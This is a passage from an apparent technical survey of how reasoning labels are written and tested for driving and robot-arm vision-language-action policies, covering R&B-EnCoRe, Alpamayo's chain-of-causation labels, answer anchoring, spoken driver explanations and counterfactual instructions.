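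Other tests of driving policies give mixed results. *When Reasoning Helps Action* tested its correction method on v1.5 in AlpaSim, another driving simulator. On the 300 hardest clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, the total slowing after such statements almost tripled, and the share of clips with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The researchers had chosen these clips because the uncorrected policy strayed far from the recorded route, so a second attempt might have gone better anyway. But using the same model to pick the best of four complete traces left the collision rate on those clips at 15.3%. Over all 888 clips, correction lowered the collision rate only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

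*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) changes the image as well as the text. The experimenters remove an object that the policy has identified as important, such as a pedestrian, and let the policy write new text and plan a new path. The text and the path are inconsistent if the text no longer mentions the pedestrian but the car still slows, or if the car speeds up while the text still mentions the pedestrian. When both change together, the new image may have caused each change separately, so the experimenters also change the text alone. Across four driving policies and two benchmarks, they find only a weak connection between reasoning and action.

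### What could explain the contrast

Alpamayo's labels may explain its results, but the three policies differ in much more than their labels, as the descriptions by Nguyen and colleagues show. Alpamayo's labellers had to tie each decision to evidence available beforehand, while ORION's text includes a general description of the scene that is often irrelevant to the decision. At many steps, changing that description altered the effect of ORION's braking text, while changing the list of objects or the decision did not.

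| | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Scene, objects and decision, in three answers | One sentence linking a decision to its cause | Same as R1 |
| Training recordings | CARLA | Real roads | Real roads, with more data |
| Later training | None described | No reinforcement learning to match text and action | Reinforcement learning to match text and action |
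| Route from text to path | Through a compressed planning token | Path planner reads the text's internal representation | Same as R1, with a stronger vision-language model |

ORION's network may lose the meaning of the text when compressing it for the planner, however good the labels are. Alpamayo's planner can use the representation of each word. The shorter text may also help, because the decision makes up a larger part of it.

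Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for v1.5 responding more strongly than R1. That is plausible, since the training specifically rewarded a match between text and action. But v1.5 also had more data and a stronger vision-language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. R1 already responded in the right direction without that training, which suggests that the training strengthened an existing link between text and action.

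*DeepThinkVLA* provides some evidence from simulated robot arms that reinforcement learning can make a policy trained on labelled demonstrations less sensitive to a change in the robot. When the experimenters changed the limits on the arm's joints, success fell by 32.0 points for the policy trained only on labelled demonstrations and by 31.6 points for a policy without reasoning text. After reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks, the fall was 24.4 points, or 27.7 with the text removed. The text therefore accounted for 3.3 points of the 7.6-point improvement, and the other 4.3 points remained without it.

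To measure the effect of labelling, researchers would have to train the same network twice on the same recordings, once with ORION-style labels and once with Alpamayo-style labels. Before any further training, they would then insert the same texts into both policies, including shuffled and meaningless ones.

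## Attempts to write labels that matter to the decision

Writing a reasoning label helps a policy only if the text makes the action easier to predict than the image alone does, and if the policy can generate that text before predicting the action. Hindsight labels often fail the second condition because their writer already knew the action. Researchers have tried several remedies, including filtering existing labels and asking the demonstrators for their reasons.

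### Selecting text that predicts the action

Ganai and colleagues select from labels that already exist. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, works as follows on BridgeData:

1. Software makes several versions of each label by Zawalski and colleagues, dropping each of seven fields with a probability of 20%.
2. One network learns two jobs from these versions. Half the examples train it to write the text and then the action, p(z, a | o), as a robot must. The other half show it the action and train it to write the text, q(z | o, a).
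3. For each recorded step, the network writes four candidate texts with the action in view. Each candidate gets the weight w = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a).
4. Software draws one candidate, with chances proportional to the weights, and a new policy trains on the texts drawn.

The weight is easier to understand as a product:

w = p(a | z, o) · [ p(z | o) / q(z | o, a) ]

The first factor is high if the text makes the recorded action likely. The bracket is low if the network would rarely write that text without seeing the action. This invented example has three candidates, and the operator moved left towards a carrot. Real texts have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.

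| Candidate text | p(z given o) | p(a given z, o) | q(z given o, a) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask and "move left" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 60% |
| List of every object | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Long justification for going left | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10% |

The justification predicts the action almost as well as the movement phrase does. But it gets a low weight because the network is ten times as likely to write it after seeing the action as it is beforehand.

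If the network had learned both jobs perfectly, however, the method would give every candidate the same weight. By Bayes' rule, q(z | o, a) = p(z, a | o) / p(a | o), and substituting this into the weight gives w = p(a | o) for every candidate. In the example, if p(a | o) is 0.20, the exact values of q are 0.30, 0.075 and 0.025, so all three weights are 0.20 and each text has a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

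Selection therefore depends on imperfect fit. It can still work, because real networks do fit imperfectly. A network that is poor at finding directions in an image may do better when given a direction in words, and the weights can reflect that. But the weights also reflect errors in q. If the network underestimates how likely it was to write a text, that text gets too much weight, and a trace of 250 tokens leaves plenty of room for such errors.

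Ganai and colleagues prove a related result about whole fields. On average, the weights favour a field by its "information benefit", which is how much closer the field brings the network's predicted actions to the operators'. The proof assumes that both models have converged to the data. Taken literally, that assumption makes every field's benefit zero, because software dropped the fields without regard to the action. The proof still works under a weaker condition, that the network includes a field equally often whether or not it is given the action. In simulation, they found rates close to the expected 80% in both cases.

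### What the selection kept and gained

On a simulated arm, R&B-EnCoRe mostly kept movement phrases, gripper positions and subtasks. It cut back the reasons for subtasks and movements, and only about 20% of the selected texts listed the visible objects. For the real WidowX arm, it kept a different mix of object lists and reasons. For legged and wheeled robots, it favoured movements and affordances, meaning what a surface allows a robot to do, such as roll over cobbles. For cars, it favoured goals and constraints.

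The simulated-arm result fits the theory of hindsight labels, in which a rationale adds little once the movement phrase is in the context. A method designed to find text that helps predict the action kept the phrases that restate the action and removed many of the reasons for it.

Ganai and colleagues also added a field to the navigation labels that was meant to be useless, a subjective description of the weather. The share of texts containing it fell from 50% to 36.7%. According to their analysis, a field that makes no difference stays at its starting rate, and only a distracting one falls below it. The method is therefore better at removing harmful text than at removing padding.

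The table compares policies trained on all the fields with policies trained on the selected text.

| Test | All fields | Selected text | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, success | 78.6% | 79.5% | 1% higher |
| Real arm, text switched off | 63% | 80% | 27% higher |
| Real arm, text switched on | 69% | 88% | 28% higher |
| Navigation score | 19.6 | 39.4 | 101% higher |
| Car, collision metric | 0.38% | 0.30% | 21% lower |

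The paper's headline gain of 28% in manipulation matches the third row, where the policies succeeded in 18 and 23 of 26 runs, a difference that could be luck. The second row is stronger evidence, with 117 runs for each policy. In the same test, a policy trained on random subsets of fields succeeded in 62% of runs and one trained without reasoning text in 53%. But these policies generated no text while running on the robot, so the result doesn't show whether the text guides the arm. The comparison also slightly favours selection, because the policy trained on all fields needed extra training before it could act without text.

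With the text switched on, shorter traces cut the time per step from more than five seconds to about three. Ganai and colleagues noticed that long delays often made the arm drop what it was holding.

For navigation, the policy drew a path on a photograph, and no robot walked the route. The score compares the path with an expert's, with 0 for a straight line up the middle and 100 for a perfect match. The car's collisions are also calculated from predicted paths on recorded drives. Ganai and colleagues tested all of this by success or accuracy, and did not edit the selected text to see whether the action changed to match.

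### Restricting what a label may cite

NVIDIA's driving labels rely on rules for the labeller rather than on filtering afterwards. *Alpamayo-R1* calls them "chain of causation" labels and describes a set covering 700,000 video segments. The keyframe is usually half a second before the car starts to respond, for example by braking for a pedestrian. If a traffic light turns yellow or red later than that, the keyframe is the moment it changes, since the driver had no reason to stop before then. For slower situations, such as waiting for a gap in the next lane, the rules give a range of frames.

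The labelling software marks the two seconds before the keyframe and the six seconds after it as separate segments. A human annotator first lists possible causes from the earlier segment, such as a pedestrian's position or the state of a light. After discarding clips of illegal or unsafe driving, the annotator uses the later segment to choose from seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. The written reason may mention only causes already on the list, along with the route or traffic rules.

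If nothing in the first two seconds explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as unobserved. Zawalski and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, required a justification for every action.

A second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20% of the labels. They reject circular reasons and prefer the immediate cause to a background one. For instance, if the car ahead has stopped at a red light, the reason for stopping should be that car, not the light.

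People verify only about a tenth of the labels, though. Models such as GPT-5 write the rest, and their inputs include the car's path and the later video. The prompt instructs the model to take causes from the first two seconds and use the other six to identify the decision. Keeping information from later events out of these labels therefore depends largely on the model following those instructions.

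The rules also exclude impossible reasons more reliably than wrong ones. If a driver slowed to read a street sign while a pedestrian stood at the kerb, a label citing the pedestrian would pass every check. A driver may have decided earlier than the two-second window allows.

NVIDIA's researchers scored the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. On 2,000 samples, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form text. GPT-5's answers matched people's 92% of the time. Much of the gain is unsurprising, because only the structured format requires a label to name a decision and its causes.

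### How the restricted labels performed

The driving tests compared three kinds of training on the same clips. The figures below are for a model with half a billion parameters that was given its route. Each is the distance in metres between the human driver's path and the closest of six predicted paths, averaged over six seconds.

| Text before the path | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
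| None | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Description of the movement | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Chain of causation | 0.794 | 0.868 |

A plain description of the movement, such as "gentle decelerate", produced about a third of the improvement in ordinary scenes and half of it in difficult ones. The rest may come from the stated causes. But none of the three policies was trained on free-form reasons for the same clips, so the comparison can't show that the restrictions improved the driving.

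In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the policy with the full labels left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for the policy without text. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error.

*Alpamayo-R1* also reports a test of whether the model's planned paths agreed with its written reasoning. Software converted each path into simple movements and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. After training on the labels alone, the two matched on both speed and steering in 62% of cases. Even with careful labels, more than a third of the plans either contradicted their stated reasons or came with reasons that the software couldn't interpret.

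Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the reasoning then raised the reasoning score from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but it lowered the match between the text and the driving path to 53% and made the paths slightly less accurate. Adding a reward for the match raised the match to 85% and improved the paths.

Nguyen and colleagues later ran the intervention test on the R1 policy. When they gave it false text, its path shifted in the direction the text implied, but only slightly. The chain-of-causation labels are unusual because researchers have tested a policy trained on them by success, agreement and intervention.

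### Measuring how far the answer shapes the text

A labeller can obey a rule against mentioning the future and still write everything with the future in mind. Peng and colleagues measured this kind of influence in language models that write reasoning for a known answer. They call it anchoring and measure it in three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, leaving out words from the question.
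- Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in the writer's uncertainty about each next word when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much the finished text helps a model predict the answer. If the model's surprise at the answer falls from 4 bits per token to 1 after it reads the text, the score is 0.75.

The study measured 5,000 examples for each way of prompting the writer. The low reference point was reasoning written without the answer, and the high one was the answer itself, pasted in as the reasoning.

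Telling the writer to hide the answer raised trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires keeping the bear in mind. This explanation is an analogy, and the experiment shows only that anchoring increased. The instruction also made the text less useful for training. Qwen3-8B scored 33.0 on a test of multi-turn conversation after learning from text written under the strictest version of the instruction, compared with 38.2 after learning from ordinary hindsight text.

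Robot labelling prompts contain similar instructions. To produce navigation labels, Ganai and colleagues showed the labeller the expert's path drawn on the image and told it not to refer to that path. If the finding also holds for robot labels, such prompts hide the labeller's dependence on the action without reducing it.

*ThinkingVLA* (2026) takes a more open approach by asking the labelling model for two labels in separate calls. One contains forward reasoning. For the other, the model compares the current image with a future one and names the action that explains the change. This label is still written in hindsight, but it isn't presented as reasoning that came before the movement.

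### Outlining the steps before writing them

Peng and colleagues' own remedy is to have the writer outline the reasoning first. Each step gets a tag, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out results, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the outline into full reasoning. It can see the answer throughout, but the outline gives it something else to follow.

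The outline lowered lexical anchoring by 28%, trajectory anchoring by 30% and probabilistic anchoring by 22% compared with ordinary hindsight text. The share of texts low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% to 54.8%.

Students trained on this text did better too. With 100,000 training questions, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard after training on ordinary hindsight text, 56.3 after outlined text, and 59.5 when the writer had extra training in outlining. Ordinary hindsight training had lowered scores on the AIME mathematics competition, and outlined text recovered only part of that loss, reaching 40.0%, or 44.2% with the specially trained writer.

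Knowing the answer can still help. In the smaller comparison, with 16,000 questions, the best of three texts written without the answer scored 46.7, while the specially trained outline writer scored 55.1. Peng and colleagues evaluated their remedy by benchmark performance and by asking other models how much the answer appeared to have influenced the text. They did not edit a student's reasoning to see whether the student's answer changed.

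For the method to work on robots, the action would have to follow from what the policy can see, as a mathematical answer follows from its question. An image of two closed drawers doesn't determine which one to open, and an outline can't change that.

The outline would also have to avoid revealing the action. "Compare the carrot's position with the gripper's, then choose a direction" doesn't reveal it, but "go around the bowl" partly does. Many robot rationales are a single short sentence, so there is little to outline.

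Finally, the policy would have to use the text. A VLA can often predict the action directly from the image, so it could learn less anchored reasoning and still ignore it when acting. A language model, by contrast, has to work through a long calculation largely in its written steps.

This work is in some tension with R&B-EnCoRe, which gives more weight to text that makes the recorded action more probable. Peng and colleagues treat a very high score on a similar measure as a sign that the text has leaked the answer. The two are compatible if the text predicts the action and the policy could have written it without knowing the action. The bracket in R&B-EnCoRe's weight is meant to check the second condition, but the check is only as good as the network's probability estimates.

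### Asking the person who acted

If the operator's reason left no trace in the recording, no filter or prompt can recover it, so someone has to ask the operator. Most examples of this come from driving. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations for 2,050 events from 35 experienced drivers in Brisbane. Some drivers thought aloud while driving. Otherwise, a researcher in the front seat asked for a reason once the manoeuvre was over and it was safe to talk, or the driver gave one after the trip while watching a 15-second clip.

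These explanations can include things that movement-based labels miss. The interviewers asked why a driver had not slowed down or changed lanes when that might have been expected. A pipeline that detects changes in motion would not label these moments.

Most of these explanations are still hindsight, though they come from the drivers who made the decisions. The clips ran for about five seconds past the manoeuvre, so drivers knew the outcome, and people can invent sensible reasons for their own actions too. Explanations given after the drive were longer, with a median of 19 words compared with 13 in the car. Drivers explained 333 events both times, and comparing the two accounts would show how often drivers change their reasons after they have had time to think.

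Speech recorded during a task is better evidence of the demonstrator's reasoning than a label written later, especially if it comes before the action, because a plan spoken beforehand can't be an explanation fitted afterwards. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded a driving instructor who announced observations, then plans, and then made general remarks, including some about what could have happened instead. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes 9.5 hours of London driving with live commentary, but annotators still combined the commentary with their own judgement to decide how much each road user had influenced the driver.

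*Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023) reports what people said while guiding a robot arm by hand. One participant said, "Bring the robot back up slowly to avoid colliding with the cardboard boxes". The motion data would show only the slow lift, not the reason for it. Another participant mostly repeated "Keep going".

Turning speech into labels has practical problems. *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots* (2022) found that an automatic transcriber got the equivalent of 59% of the words wrong when people taught by moving the robot's arm, and 37% when they demonstrated on video. Newer systems would probably do better. Time is a harder limit, because an average BridgeData run lasts less than eight seconds, enough for about 20 words at an ordinary speaking pace. An operator could give one or two reasons per run, but not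 one for each of 38 steps.

None of this helps with demonstrations that already exist, and new projects still tend to infer intent. In *I See What You Want* (November 2026), a paper about recognising a robot operator's intent, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the actions and grouped them into goals, while another model set the timing. People checked about half of the 6,600 runs. They could correct a badly described goal, but they had not operated the robot themselves.

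One way around the problem is to use a simulator, where the demonstrator can be a program. In *SimLingo* (2025), software saves the state of a driving simulator and uses the expert program's target speed to write a commentary on each step. The software can identify the object that was the main reason for that speed, so it can put the actual cause in the label. This works only when the demonstrator's decisions can be inspected, which rules out human operators.

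So far, the evidence for spoken reasons is more about the explanations than the actions. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues' benchmarks test whether models can classify drivers' explanations and write similar ones. They do not measure whether a car drives better with such labels, or whether its path follows them.

### Adding actions that nobody took

A policy may not use even a true reason if the image already determines the action. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for instructions. If every recording of a corridor shows the robot going straight, a policy can ignore its instruction and still predict the action correctly. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found this failure in simulation, where existing VLAs did poorly on new instructions and carried out familiar tasks instead.

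The remedy is to pair one image with several instructions, each with a different action. If a plate is visible in a BridgeData run labelled "put the corn in the pot", Gemini 2.5 Pro might generate the instruction "put the corn on the plate". Two existing robot models then supply a matching subtask and action. Glossop and colleagues made 500,000 such additions from about 60,000 runs without collecting new demonstrations.

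They want the instruction ℓ to carry information about the action that the image lacks. A simple command *c*, such as "turn left", gives a lower limit on that information:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If the robot always goes straight in the corridor, both terms are zero. If going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping are equally common there, and the instruction always determines which one applies, the limit is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The left side is also the most that using the instruction can lower a policy's training loss, so training now rewards using it.

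Eleven people judged 440 labels from the navigation data and accepted about 70% of the added counterfactual labels and 60% of the hindsight ones. Some of the invented routes would probably have ended in a collision. Still, a wheeled robot trained on the added labels succeeded about twice as often as one trained on hindsight instructions alone, a gain of 27 percentage points. On a real arm, success also roughly doubled when other objects made the task ambiguous. Without those objects, the two policies did about equally well, perhaps because the image alone was then enough to identify the task.

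Glossop and colleagues tested the method by measuring how often the robot succeeded. In the ambiguous scenes, the robot had to follow the words to succeed, so these results are better evidence that the policy depends on the words than most success rates are. However, the words were instructions from a person, not reasons the policy wrote for itself.

Extending the idea to reasoning labels is harder, because many of them describe facts. Two different instructions can both be valid for one image, but "the carrot is on the left" and "the carrot is on the right" can't both be true. Training a policy to act on the false label would teach it to follow mistaken text over the image, which is how Alpamayo v1.5 came to hit pedestrians in simulation. Moving the carrot in the image would make the false label true, but the policy could then choose the action from the image alone and ignore the label again.

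Labels that state a choice avoid this problem. If a bowl blocks the way and there is room on both sides, "go around it on the left" and "go around it on the right" both suit the same image. Pairing each sentence with its own movement would encourage the policy to follow the sentence. A rationale such as "because the bowl is in the way" would not have this effect, because it is equally true of both movements.
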